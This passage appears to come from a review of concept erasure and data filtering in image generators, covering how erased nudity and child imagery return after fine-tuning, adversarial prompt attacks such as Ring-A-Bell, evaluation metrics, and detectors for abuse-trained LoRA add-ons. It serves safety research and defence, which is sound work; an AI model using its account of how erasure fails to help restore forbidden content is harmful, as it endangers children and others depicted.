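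Relearning can also happen partly by accident, if someone trains a model on unchecked pictures from the web. Li, Gu and colleagues mixed sexual images into otherwise harmless training sets. Once these made up a fifth of the pictures, most of the erased models produced nudity nearly as often as the unmodified model. ResAlign's rate stayed well below the others' but also rose with the share of sexual images.

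Other researchers have designed defences specifically against relearning, such as the one in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024). *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) presents an attack that reverses leading methods based on fine-tuning, and a more resistant method, DiMUM. Resistance to one attack is useful, but it doesn't show whether the method would withstand training on more pictures or for longer.

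The SHACE team concedes that no existing weight-editing method, including its own, has a general guarantee against explicit relearning. Li, Gu and colleagues go further and argue that perfect resistance to harmful data may be impossible, because an attacker can train the model on the erased content as if it were new, and these models learn new things quickly.

### Remembering or learning again

Liu and Zhang take the recovered objects as evidence that ESD and UCE left the underlying knowledge largely intact. That may be true, but this retraining gives the generator information about the target, as do the probes that start from pictures of it. A generator that can learn an unfamiliar dog from four photographs could presumably relearn a garbage truck it had completely lost.

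Their results for artists' styles suggest that some of the recovery was new learning. On their measure of similarity to Rembrandt's style, the unmodified model scored 0.19. The ESD model scored 0.04 before retraining on pictures and 0.87 afterward. A model that had only regained its old ability should have scored about 0.19, so the much higher score probably reflects the new pictures.

The reversed signal returned ESD's average style score almost exactly to its original level, which looks more like recovered knowledge. But as the formula is written, the signal seems to come from the unerased model, which could have supplied the missing content itself.

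In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment on image classifiers that would settle whether erasure survives later training if it were run on image generators. They made classifiers forget particular training examples, which lowered accuracy on those examples to about 50 percent. After they fine-tuned the classifiers on only the remaining examples, accuracy on the forgotten ones rose to nearly 100 percent. A classifier trained from scratch without the forgotten examples stayed at 50 percent, so the extra accuracy must have come from something the unlearned classifiers had retained.

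Siddiqui and colleagues could also predict which classifiers would resist relearning, partly from how far unlearning had moved their weights from the originals. They used this to design unlearning methods that better resist relearning. Their results may not carry over to image generators, or to removing whole concepts instead of individual examples.

Retraining on unrelated images offers similar evidence for image generators. Four pictures of a dog can't teach a model to draw a gun, so when ESD's rate of generating guns rose from 2 to 24 percent, the knowledge of guns almost certainly came from the weights. This is better evidence of incomplete removal than the higher rates Liu and Zhang achieved by training on the target.

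Removing more of the retained knowledge should help if that knowledge comes back during training on unrelated images. It may not help if the model simply learns quickly from pictures of the target, because even a model trained on filtered data would be vulnerable to that.

### Checking again after every change

The SHACE team proposes addressing safety throughout a model's life. Developers would design erasure with later training in mind, and every adaptation would require a new test. Passing a test at release would then apply only to the weights tested.

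*SPQR* includes such a test in its benchmark. It measures how much harmful output increases after harmless fine-tuning, Δ, and converts this to a robustness score:

1 / (1 + e^Δ)

The benchmark combines this robustness score with scores for safety, picture quality and how well pictures match their prompts, using an average that heavily penalises a low score on any of them. A model that is exactly as safe after retraining as before gets 0.5 for robustness, not 1, so the number is useful mainly for ranking methods, as Alam and colleagues intend.

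A company that fine-tunes models for customers could test each model on a fixed set of prompts after fine-tuning and withhold any that fails. The test has to include enough images, because a model that produces forbidden content in 2 percent of its images would pass a 50-image test more than a third of the time.

With an open-weight model, checking whether erased content has returned is up to whoever retrained it. Someone who retrained the model to recover forbidden content won't check, and a shop that taught the model to draw its vase may not know there is anything to check. Suriyakumar and colleagues ask whether the original developer must erase content permanently or whether responsibility passes to a user who brings it back by accident. When the retraining is innocent, the developer is much better placed to act, because it knows what it erased and can try the common kinds of customisation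 before releasing the weights.

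## Removing the content before training

An edited model can start generating undesired content again because its weights still encode some of it. Removing that content before training should avoid this, because a model can't recover images it never trained on. OpenAI and Stability AI both filtered the training data of large generators, with mixed results.

### DALL·E 2 and a model without people

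OpenAI trained DALL·E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned images, after removing those with graphic violence or sexual content. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that OpenAI trained classifiers on a few hundred examples, improved them by having people label difficult cases, and set them to remove any doubtful image. The classifiers removed about 5 percent of the dataset, although most of those images did not break any rules. OpenAI accepted the loss because it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget.

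To check the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier generator, GLIDE, one on all the data and one on the filtered data. The filtered copy produced less explicit content. But when prompted for a chief executive, it produced almost only men, while the unfiltered copy produced men more often than women. The filters had cut the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14 percent and "man" by 6 percent. OpenAI suspects that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers were also biased.

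Its remedy was to give some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. Another classifier estimates whether a picture x comes from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and training multiplies the picture's error by

P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

Suppose a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes half of the cats and three-quarters of the dogs. Cats now make up two-thirds of the data. The formula gives each remaining cat a weight of 0.75 and each dog 1.5, so the two groups count equally again. In OpenAI's data, this reduced the changes for "woman" and "man" to about 1 percent. Weighting restores proportions but not variety. If a filter removed every picture of a woman swimming, weighting the remaining pictures would not replace them.

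OpenAI later loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for the most serious kinds, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). This gave it more training data and reduced the bias against generating women. An early version of DALL·E 3 could still produce nudity, so OpenAI also relied on other safeguards, including refusals and a check on every finished picture.

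OpenAI had earlier tried a much more drastic filter on a small model it released for anyone to download. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues removed pictures of people from the model's training data, along with many violent images and hate symbols (*GLIDE*, 2021). They set the classifier that detected people to miss fewer than 1 percent of the pictures containing them. In a test on 1,024 pictures, they found no people in those that passed. A sample of that size can't rule out that about 0.3 percent of the pictures that pass show people, which would be 300,000 in every 100 million.

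Testers who tried hostile prompts never got a recognisable human from the filtered model. When Nichol and colleagues paired it with a version of CLIP trained on unfiltered data, it produced some face-like shapes. A model that can't draw people is of little use to most customers. The filtered model also drew the recycling symbol less faithfully than a similar unfiltered model did, although nobody had filtered that symbol out. The researchers suspect that the smaller dataset caused this.

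### Stable Diffusion 2

Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2 from scratch on part of LAION-5B, a public collection of about five billion captioned web images. According to the *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, the company used a classifier to filter explicit pornographic material out of the training data.

Retraining on filtered data took 150,000 GPU-hours, according to Gandikota and colleagues, who compared the result with the unfiltered Stable Diffusion 1.4. On the I2P prompts, the filtered model produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 for the unfiltered model and 134 for ESD. Erased content can return to an ESD model after unrelated training, so the lower count doesn't make ESD's removal more complete. But the filtered model still produced nudity without any retraining or unusual attack.

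These figures also can't isolate the effect of the filter, because Stable Diffusion 2 processes prompts differently. The new version was worse at drawing celebrities and imitating particular artists. Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, attributed this to how the model encodes data, not to any filtering of artists (Fortune, 2022). The same change could have affected how much nudity the model generates.

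In *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024), Wu, Shen and colleagues tested three versions of Stable Diffusion on 1,334 prompts likely to produce unsafe images, generating ten images per prompt. A safety checker flagged 20.9 percent of the images from version 1.5, 14.4 percent from version 2.1 and 11.3 percent from the later SD-XL. Stability AI hasn't disclosed what filtering it used for SD-XL. Version 2.1 produced fewer sexual images for explicit requests, but some prompts about art still produced nude figures. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) also found nudity in version 2.1's images and concluded that simple filtering is not enough.

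By then Stability AI had already loosened the filter to reduce false positives and fine-tuned version 2.0 with the new setting, according to *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022). The company reported better anatomy and hands in the new release. As with DALL·E 3, the developer gave up some filtering to get better pictures of people.

### A controlled test of filtering

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same generator repeatedly and varied only its data. Their definition of "unsafe" covered nine categories, including nudity, violence, weapons and hate. They generated 10,000 images with each model, 9,000 of them from prompts that sought unsafe content. With about eight million training pictures, they got these results:

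| Unsafe share of training pictures | Unsafe share of generated images |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Filtering reduced unsafe images, but even the model trained on no pictures labelled unsafe produced one about one time in six. On harmless prompts, every model produced unsafe images close to 1 percent of the time, so ordinary users would hardly notice the filter's effect.

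Pictures that the filter missed don't seem to explain the remainder. When the researchers kept only pictures that four classifiers all labeled safe, the rate fell only to 13.6 percent. Most of their experiments used AI-generated training pictures, and switching to filtered real ones raised the rate to 23.1 percent. Using a text encoder that other researchers had trained to unlearn unsafe meanings lowered the rate from 16.6 to 9.6 percent.

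Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the generator can probably combine safe elements into unsafe images. Their results for separate categories fit this explanation. Nudity and sexual content, which a model has to learn to draw, increased most consistently with the share of unsafe training data. Hate and humiliation, which often depend on how ordinary things are arranged, showed no clear relationship with that share. How much unsafe output remains is less certain, because estimates from the four classifiers range from 9 to 19 percent.

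The benefit of filtering also shrank with later training. Fine-tuning the filtered model on a small set of attractive pictures, all labelled safe by the four classifiers, raised its unsafe rate from 16.6 to 25.3 percent. The researchers suggest that the model simply became better at drawing. This makes tests that retrain erased models on harmless pictures harder to interpret, because better drawing could also cause part of any increase in unsafe images, although training on four photographs of a dog is unlikely to improve a model's drawing.

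### Combining permitted parts

A generator is useful largely because it can draw combinations that were rare or absent in its training data. For example, GLIDE could draw a corgi wearing a bow tie and a birthday hat, though it failed to draw a car with triangular wheels or a mouse hunting a lion. Nichol and colleagues found that models trained on their full dataset were much better at unusual combinations than the one trained on filtered data. As developers improve a model in general, they can less safely assume that it won't combine two things it learned separately.

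If a forbidden picture combines A and B, a developer therefore has to do more than delete the pictures that show both. Creţu and colleagues write the filtered dataset as

D \ D_C′

where D is the full dataset, C′ is the set of concepts to filter, and D_C′ contains every picture that shows at least one of them. To prevent the combination, C′ must include A or B. For child sexual abuse material, the two ingredients are children and sexual content.

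According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, Mostaque told users that an open model couldn't contain both children and sexual content, and Stability AI removed the sexual content. Child-safety organisations, including Thorn, recommend removing images of children from datasets that include adult sexual content. Creţu and colleagues note that companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow the organisations' recommendations.

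Either choice also removes legitimate pictures. A filter for sexual content is likely to catch some paintings and medical images, and a filter for children removes family photographs and school scenes. Filtering out all people would remove both the sexual content and the children, but few developers would accept a generator like the filtered GLIDE.

Creţu and colleagues tested the removal of children, partly because "under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit". They counted drawings, sculptures and partial views of a child's body as well as photographs, because a model might learn a child's shape from any of them.

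### Finding every child in a dataset

They first tested more than 20 automatic ways of detecting children. Some looked for words in the caption, some estimated ages from faces, and some asked an AI model whether a picture showed a child. They ran the tests on hand-labelled samples from two collections of web images: CC3M, which covers many subjects, and LAION-Face, in which every picture contains a detected face. The table shows the method that found the most children for each kind of information.

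| Information used | Children found, CC3M | False alarms, CC3M | Children found, LAION-Face | False alarms, LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption | 58.8% | 5.9% | 67.5% | 7.0% |
| Picture | 87.9% | 10.9% | 86.1% | 7.1% |
| Both | 93.9% | 35.0% | 92.4% | 13.3% |

The best method detects 94 percent of pictures of children. In a collection of two billion pictures, 7 percent of which show children (roughly the share in CC3M), it would still miss about 8.5 million of them.

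Filtering would also discard many harmless pictures. In the CC3M sample, about two-thirds of the flagged pictures contained no child. The best method for LAION-Face would have taken almost 33 years to label the whole collection one picture at a time, so the researchers used a faster one that found 87.3 percent of the pictures containing children. The faster method still took nine days on eight high-end processors.

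### Models trained on the filtered data

Creţu and colleagues then trained generators of the Stable Diffusion 1 design with and without the filter. They trained the image network from scratch, with the same settings and starting weights each time. As is common in industry, they kept a text encoder and an autoencoder that others had already trained.

The researchers tried to generate images of a child wearing glasses as a lawful substitute for illegal images. The glasses stood in for sexual content, as a harmless element that a model would have to combine with a child. Paid raters judged whether each picture showed a child wearing glasses, and a picture counted as a success if the rater was at least slightly confident that it did.

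With prompts the researchers wrote, it took 12 tries to reach a 95 percent chance of at least one success on the model trained on filtered CC3M, and 9 on the one trained on filtered LAION-Face. An automated search for better prompts reduced these numbers to 9 and 7. Twelve tries correspond to a success rate of about 22 percent per picture and take one minute at five seconds per picture. By the measure of effort that Creţu and colleagues propose for complete removal, filtering gave these models almost no protection.

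The filter clearly made the generated children look older, but it did not remove them. Raters estimated their average age at between 7 and 8 for the unfiltered models and about 15 for the filtered ones. After the researchers accounted for differences in style and quality, the gap was at least six years for both kinds of prompting. The filter may have had this effect because detectors miss teenagers more often than small children, who are easier to tell from adults. An average of 15 is also close enough to 18 that some successes must have depended on a rater's guess about age.

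A short round of fine-tuning on ordinary pictures of children undid most of the filter's effect. The filtered CC3M model then needed only one more try than its unfiltered counterpart, and the filtered LAION-Face model needed no extra tries. More than half of the age difference also disappeared. In a small test with five raters, personalisation appeared to work as well on the filtered models as on the unfiltered ones.

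These filters were imperfect. To test perfect filtering, Creţu and colleagues used Sprigatito, the Pokémon too new for Stable Diffusion 1.4 to draw from prompts alone. After they fine-tuned the model on pictures of Sprigatito, 87 of 100 generated images showed it wearing glasses. The name contains the Spanish word for "kitten", which might have helped the model, so they repeated the test with the letters of the name scrambled and got 85 out of 100.

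They conclude that filtering images of children out of the training data gives limited protection to closed-weight models and none to open-weight ones. The conclusion about open-weight models is right for anyone willing to fine-tune a model, but not for people who use a downloaded model unchanged.

### Women, mothers and playgrounds

Filtering children out of the training data also changed pictures of other things. Creţu and colleagues prompted the models for a woman, a mother and a playground, 50 times each, and had people rate the images.

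Filtering made playgrounds harder to generate for the model trained on LAION-Face, but not for the one trained on CC3M. This is probably because every picture in LAION-Face contains a face, and the faces in a playground mostly belong to children, so the filter removed most of the playgrounds as well. More than half of the pictures in CC3M contain no people, which would leave plenty of empty playgrounds.

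Mothers looked older with both filtered models. With LAION-Face, women and mothers appeared more often as paintings or in other stylised forms than as realistic photographs. The researchers thought more of the mothers wore head coverings, but they didn't measure this.

A filter with fewer false alarms solved some of these problems and created others. Mothers generated by the LAION-Face model no longer looked significantly older, and women no longer looked more stylised. But the CC3M model now produced fewer playgrounds and more stylised mothers. Some of the damage therefore seems to come from correctly removing images of children, which often also show mothers or playgrounds.

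A standard measure of image quality showed almost none of the changes to particular subjects that Creţu and colleagues found. It differed significantly in only two of their comparisons, because it averages over a wide range of subjects. Friedrich and colleagues relied mainly on similar averages when they reported that filtering did not measurably reduce image quality. Their result may well hold for images in general, but it doesn't rule out similar changes to particular subjects.

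### Better detectors and larger models

Supporters of filtering could object that these experiments used mediocre detectors and small models. Better detectors would probably help prevent misuse by prompting. The classifier used to filter GLIDE's training data missed less than 1 percent of the people in it, and the filtered model never produced a recognisable person for its testers. Creţu and colleagues accept that an imperfect filter might remove enough pictures to make misuse by prompting impossible. They suggest finding out which pictures matter most, since a distant figure in a crowd may contribute little to a model's ability to depict children.

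The effect of scale is harder to predict. Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to work less well on larger datasets, because the same detector would miss more pictures of children. They note that the LAION-Face model, which was trained on more data, needed fewer tries than the CC3M model. But LAION-Face also had a higher proportion of children left after filtering. They estimate that the filter missed about 9,800 children in CC3M and 519,000 in LAION-Face, or roughly 0.6 and 2.1 percent of the remaining pictures. It is therefore unclear from this comparison whether the number or the proportion made the difference.

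Friedrich and colleagues tested the effect of the number of unsafe training pictures separately from that of their share of the dataset. When they put the same 96,000 unsafe pictures into a dataset of one million instead of eight million, the rate of unsafe outputs rose from 20.6 to 26.2 percent. When they shrank the dataset to one million but kept the unsafe share at 1.2 percent, the rate didn't change significantly. If pictures of children follow the same pattern, a larger dataset wouldn't by itself weaken a filter. But eight million pictures is far below commercial scale, and the researchers limit their claim to a fixed amount of training.

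Larger datasets should reduce some of the side effects, since more images of playgrounds would remain after filtering. Creţu and colleagues expect other distortions to persist at any dataset size, because the filter will still remove some kinds of images more often than others, such as images of certain kinds of mothers.

Neither improvement would help much with open-weight models. In the Pokémon test, the training data contained no missed pictures of the character, yet fine-tuning still taught the model to draw it. A larger, more capable model might be even easier to teach.

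### What the stand-in can show

Creţu and colleagues chose glasses because they alter a face and can affect whether a viewer recognises a child. But glasses are a small addition to a picture, and illegal material is more complex. A filtered model might need many more than 12 tries to produce it, or might fail altogether. The test also covers only pictures with faces, hardly any of which show much of the body, so it could miss other ways a filter fails.

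The results for children should carry over better than the results for the combination. The filter was supposed to remove children, but the filtered models still drew a child wearing glasses in about a fifth to a third of attempts, which is direct evidence that they could still depict children. The claim that such a model could combine children with sexual content is an inference from how generators handle harmless subjects.

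British law may eventually allow a more direct test. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) reported that developers could be criminally liable for creating child abuse material even when testing a model's safety. The government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, proposed letting ministers authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation to run these tests. Ministers proposed the necessary legal defence as amendments to the Crime and Policing Bill, which the House of Lords debated in November 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to the government's page on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

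## How a claim of erasure is tested

Developers who filter a model's training data or edit its weights usually support their claims of erasure with a few standard scores. They run a fixed set of prompts and count the pictures in which a detector finds the target, test the model with adversarial prompts, and check that its other pictures haven't deteriorated. Each score misses some failures, and even a perfect result supports a much weaker claim than complete removal.

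### Prompts and detectors

Most tests of nudity use I2P. Its 4,703 prompts are realistic because they came from real users, but most of them don't lead to nudity even in an unedited model. In *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) generated one image per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and had three experts label each one. The experts found violence in 10.1 percent of the images, horror in 20.7 percent and nudity in 15.5 percent, so about 84 percent of an unedited model's images would pass an I2P test for nudity.

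Offensive prompts don't necessarily make a harder test. Chen and colleagues also used 500 prompts from the forum 4chan, all rated highly toxic by a Google tool. Only 23 percent of the images were unsafe, the lowest share among their four prompt sets, perhaps because many of the prompts were opinions with little to draw. Another of the sets, 30 prompts built from templates, produced unsafe images 76 percent of the time. The same model can look much safer or more dangerous depending on the prompts.

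Researchers then have to determine which pictures show the target. For nudity, they usually use NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts and gives each one a confidence score, but can't detect violence. They also choose the minimum score that counts as a detection, which may help explain why papers report different totals for the same model and prompts.

The count of explicit body parts also falls if a model stops drawing people. To check for this, Chen and colleagues took the percentage reduction in explicit body parts and subtracted the percentage reduction in other parts, such as feet and bellies. SalUn, which retrains the weights most involved in producing the target, scored −6.4 points, so it reduced the other parts more than the explicit ones.

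Q16 is a broader detector, built on CLIP, that labels a picture as inappropriate or not. It is named after question 16 in a questionnaire for documenting datasets, which asks whether any of the data might be offensive, insulting or threatening, or might cause anxiety. Q16 gives gore, hate symbols and nudity the same label, so the total number of flagged pictures can fall even if the rate for one of these categories stays the same.

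Chen and colleagues compared NudeNet and three other detectors with the experts' labels. They chose a model that answers written questions about a picture, because it was accurate and could detect any concept. The detectors' results still differed from people's judgments, partly on abstract art and badly drawn pictures. Erasure often lowers picture quality, so a detector that works well on the original model's pictures may work less well on the erased model's.

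Detector errors matter most when the target is rare. If p is the true share of pictures that show the target, the detector flags a share

q = s·p + f·(1 − p)

where s is the share of target pictures it catches and f is the share of other pictures it flags by mistake. Suppose s is 90 percent and f is 2 percent. The detector would flag 2.00 percent of the pictures from a perfectly erased model, and 2.09 percent from a model that produces the target once in 1,000 pictures. On I2P, that is a difference of about four flags in nearly a hundred. People have to look at the flagged pictures to tell the two models apart, and at a sample of the unflagged ones to estimate how many the detector missed.

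### Attacks and picture quality

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack gets an erased model to produce the target. It depends on what counts as an attempt. Suppose each image made from an attack prompt has a 5 percent chance of showing the target. The rate is 5 percent if each image counts as an attempt, but about 40 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰) if each attempt is a prompt that generates ten images and succeeds when at least one shows the target.

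The strength of a test also depends on whether the attacker adapted the prompts to the model. Chen and colleagues used Ring-A-Bell, an automated attack that writes hostile prompts without access to the model's weights. This is a realistic test for a closed service but a mild one for an open-weight model, because an attacker can search for prompts that exploit that model's weaknesses.

The CLIP score is the cosine of the angle between CLIP's vectors for a picture and a text, usually multiplied by 100. Researchers want it low for the target and high for everything else. Averages of this score hide rare failures. If pictures of horses scored 28 against the word "horse" and other pictures scored 18, a model that drew a horse 1 percent of the time would average 18.1.

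FID compares two collections of pictures. A network turns every picture into a list of features, and the score is

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of each collection, Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the features vary together, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. Lower is better. Because FID describes whole collections, it can miss damage to one subject, such as donkeys, and it doesn't check whether a picture matches its prompt. Some papers compare a model's pictures with real photographs and others with the unedited model's pictures, so readers can't compare their scores directly.

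### Thirteen methods under the same conditions

Chen and colleagues describe their work as the first systematic study of erasing "not safe for work" content. They tested 13 methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, counting three strengths of Safe Latent Diffusion and two versions of ESD separately. In the main test, each method had to remove nudity, violence and horror together, using the same 14 keywords. Methods that also needed pictures received 600 generated ones. The measure was the proportion of unsafe images removed,

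(N₀ − N) / N₀

where N₀ is the number of unsafe images from the unmodified model and N is the number after erasure. The table shows nine of the 13. FID here compares pictures made from ordinary captions with real photographs.

| Method | Unsafe images removed, four prompt sets | Unsafe images removed, Ring-A-Bell prompts | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest | 91.8% | 96.1% | 33.4 |
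| AdvUnlearn | 70.6% | 94.0% | 22.2 |
| SalUn | 64.0% | 55.9% | 24.7 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 58.4% | 32.0% | 24.0 |
| MACE | 33.5% | 85.0% | 51.2 |
| Concept Ablation | 29.0% | 22.2% | 19.3 |
| UCE | 26.1% | 45.6% | 33.7 |
| SPM | 5.5% | 5.8% | 19.4 |
| ESD-u | 5.4% | 24.4% | 17.8 |

ESD-u had the best image quality but removed almost nothing in the main test. An edit that has little effect can easily achieve a good FID score. Raising Safe Latent Diffusion from its medium to its strongest setting removed far more unsafe images but worsened its FID from 24.0 to 33.4.

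The ranking also changed under attack. A plain negative prompt removed 71.7 percent of unsafe images in the main test, but only 6.0 percent of the nudity produced by Ring-A-Bell's prompts. MACE did much better under attack than in the main test. The setup may explain part of that change, because the researchers used separate versions of each method for nudity, violence and horror in the attack test. They name AdvUnlearn as the most robust method, although the strongest Safe Latent Diffusion setting scored slightly higher. They consider that setting unsuitable for open models because users can remove its code.

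In this test, ESD-u removed only 6.4 percent of unsafe images on the I2P prompts, although its paper had reported 83 percent fewer exposed body parts on the same prompts. The two tests used different detectors and counted different things, and this one required ESD-u to remove three broad themes at once. Chen and colleagues attribute its weak performance to settings that need tuning for each concept. The published figure could badly mislead a developer who relied on it for a different concept.

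Methods that change the weights had the most trouble with horror, which often depends on mood rather than on a recognisable object. Concept Ablation and MACE performed about as well with 20 training pictures as with 1,000, while SalUn depended more on having many.

### What a perfect score proves

Suppose a developer runs every I2P prompt once, and the detector finds no nudity in the 4,703 images. If the true average rate over these prompts is p, the chance of such a clean result is at most

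(1 − p)^4,703

If the generator produced undesired images at a rate of 0.064 percent, the test would still have a 5 percent chance of finding none. At 95 percent confidence, the developer can therefore rule out only rates above 0.064 percent, or about 640 images per million similar requests.

The limit is higher if the detector misses some pictures that contain nudity. It rises to about 800 per million if the detector catches 80 percent of them, and to nearly 1,300 per million if it catches half.

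Most I2P prompts are also poor tests of whether nudity has been erased. In Chen and colleagues' run, only about 730 led the unmodified model to produce any. If the other prompts would not have produced nudity anyway, the test effectively has only about 730 images, and the limit for requests that would otherwise lead to nudity is 0.41 percent, or about 4,100 per million.

All these limits concern averages, and one image per prompt gives little information about any single prompt. If three of the 4,703 prompts each produced nudity 60 percent of the time, about 6 percent of tests (0.4³) would still find no nudity from any of the three. Someone who discovered one of those prompts would have a 94 percent chance of generating nudity within three tries.

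A clean I2P result also doesn't show what the model will do after someone retrains it, or how it will respond to other kinds of input, such as uploaded pictures, specially chosen noise or a text vector found by search.

### Average improvement and remaining failures

Researchers who edit models usually report how much an edit improves the average result. That measure is suitable for debiasing or updating a hairstyle, but to judge safety, a developer needs to know how many failures remain and how often the worst input still produces the undesired content.

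The two approaches can make the same result look very different. The strongest version of Safe Latent Diffusion removed 91.8 percent of unsafe images. The experts had labelled about 3,390 of the unmodified model's 8,015 images unsafe, and if the automatic detector flagged a similar number, about 280 unsafe images remained. RASteer cut exposed body parts from 612 to 13, a reduction of 98 percent, but if each of the 13 appeared in a different image, the failure rate was still about 2,800 per million images.

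The same percentage reduction can also leave different failure rates, depending on the starting rate. A 90 percent reduction leaves the target in 4 percent of images if it began in 40 percent, and in 0.1 percent if it began in 1 percent. A safety report should therefore give the number of failures, the number of images and the results for the worst prompts, even if the average looks excellent.

### When the test itself would be illegal

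For most concepts, a tester who doubts a result can generate more pictures, but generating child sexual abuse material can itself be a crime. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, note that in the United States and several other jurisdictions even attempting to generate it is unlawful, whatever the purpose or outcome.

Researchers therefore test erasure on harmless substitutes, such as images of a child wearing glasses, which Creţu and colleagues used. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) warn in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* that the results may not carry over to illegal content. A model may represent the illegal content differently from the substitute, and offenders may customise models in ways that researchers haven't simulated. Nobody has established which substitutes, if any, give reliable conclusions.

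Suriyakumar and colleagues, who include researchers from the child-safety organisation Thorn, tried to avoid generating pictures altogether. They examined LoRA add-ons, the small files that adapt a generator to a new subject and that people share on hosting platforms. Their method, Gaussian probing, combines an add-on with its base model and feeds the result grids of random noise. The program runs the denoising steps without a written prompt and records activations inside the network. It never turns the latent into a picture. The add-on's fingerprint is the average

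Φ(Δ) = (1 / mT) Σⱼ Σₜ Hₜ(Δ, νⱼ)

where Δ is the add-on's change to the weights, νⱼ is one of m noise grids, and Hₜ is the activation at step t out of T. A simple classifier then learns to separate the fingerprints of harmful and harmless add-ons.

A classifier that reads an add-on's weights directly can pick up irrelevant clues. On the platform CivitAI, add-ons for adult content tended to make larger changes to the weights, and the size of the changes alone predicted the add-ons' content about as well as the researchers' raw-weight method did. An uploader could easily disguise the size of the changes. When the researchers rescaled the changes to equal size, the raw-weight method's AUROC (the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful example above a random harmless one) fell from 0.920 to 0.832. The AUROC of Gaussian probing rose from 0.924 to 0.943.

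The main test included add-ons specialised for child sexual abuse material, which stayed with organisations authorised to hold them. The classifier identified all 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, all 34 for SDXL and all 74 for FLUX.1-dev. It wrongly flagged under 1 percent of ordinary add-ons for the two Stable Diffusion models and 4.2 percent for FLUX, where computing and operational-security constraints limited the researchers to four noise grids instead of 512. It also flagged 1.9 percent of adult-content add-ons for FLUX, some of which may have been trained partly on abuse material.

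This is an impressive result from small samples. Finding 18 out of 18 add-ons is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with missing up to 15 percent of similar ones, and finding 74 out of 74 is compatible with missing up to 4 percent. At a false alarm rate of 4.2 percent, a large platform would flag 4,200 of every 100,000 harmless uploads. Suriyakumar and colleagues present their findings as evidence that the two kinds of add-on can be separated, and they don't claim near-perfect detection in practice.

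### Specialised is different from capable

The researchers labelled an add-on harmful if someone had trained it directly on child sexual abuse material, so the classifier learned to recognise that kind of training. The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than the one in WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, a press release about the research, which describes the technique as determining whether a model can produce such material.

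A general-purpose model might produce the same content by combining things it learned separately, without anyone specialising it for abuse. Two add-ons that look harmless alone might also produce it together. Suriyakumar and colleagues exclude such combinations from their task and leave assessing base models as an open problem. A clean result can therefore help a platform screen uploads, but it can't prove that an erased model has lost a capability.

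Extending the method to certify that a generator cannot produce the content would be difficult. A classifier learns from labelled examples, so researchers would need generators already known to be unable to produce it. To label those generators, they would need a way to test for that inability, which is what the classifier is supposed to provide.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have developed an even cheaper screen. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, read an add-on's weights without running the model at all. In a simplified add-on, the change to a layer is

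ΔW = γ w aᵀ

where a is the cue that activates the add-on, w is what it adds to the layer's output, and γ is its strength. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, recovers the direction of w whatever the values of γ and the length of a. This makes the fingerprint hard to disguise by rescaling the weights or changing the trigger word.

Researchers trained 300 harmless add-ons on faces of different apparent ages, and a classifier separated child, youth and adult with an AUROC of 0.993. The classifier doesn't need the uploader's description, which is often uninformative. Only 21 percent of the 63,288 image add-ons the researchers collected from a hosting platform came with detailed training records.

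But an add-on trained on pictures of children may be innocent, such as one a parent made from family photographs. The experiment shows that the subject's age can be detected from the weights, but it does not show that abuse can be. Africa and colleagues propose training the screen only on such lawful substitutes, so someone authorised to handle the real material would still have to check whether the screen works on add-ons trained on it.

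### What the law asks and permits

Whether an image generator is legal can depend on things an erasure score doesn't measure, such as the intent behind it. Mai and colleagues compare the law of England and Wales with that of the United States. Britain's new offence covers image generators made with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material, so it isn't enough to show that a general-purpose model can produce such material. Texas law also focuses on intent, while Tennessee law focuses on what a tool was designed for. Minnesota law focuses on what a tool does, and forbids services from letting users undress an identifiable person in a picture.

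Intent is hard to establish from a model alone. If police seize a generator without any prompts or outputs, they may have to argue intent from how specialised the generator is, and no court has yet decided how much specialisation is enough. Responsibility is also hard to assign when someone combines a general program for filling in pictures with an add-on trained on one person's face, because neither is necessarily an abuse generator by itself.

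Mai and colleagues also ask whether a model's weights could legally count as images. Guidance in both jurisdictions treats data that can be converted into an image as equivalent to the image. A zip file plainly qualifies, but weights encode a general ability to generate images, and recovering a particular training picture from them is usually difficult. One study they cite examined 350,000 of the most-duplicated pictures in a training set and found only 109 near-copies. If courts did accept that weights can contain images, offences concerning images could apply to models directly.

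A detector also can't apply some legal standards from the picture alone. Under American federal law, the legality of a wholly synthetic image of a child depends partly on whether it is obscene, which involves community standards and artistic value.

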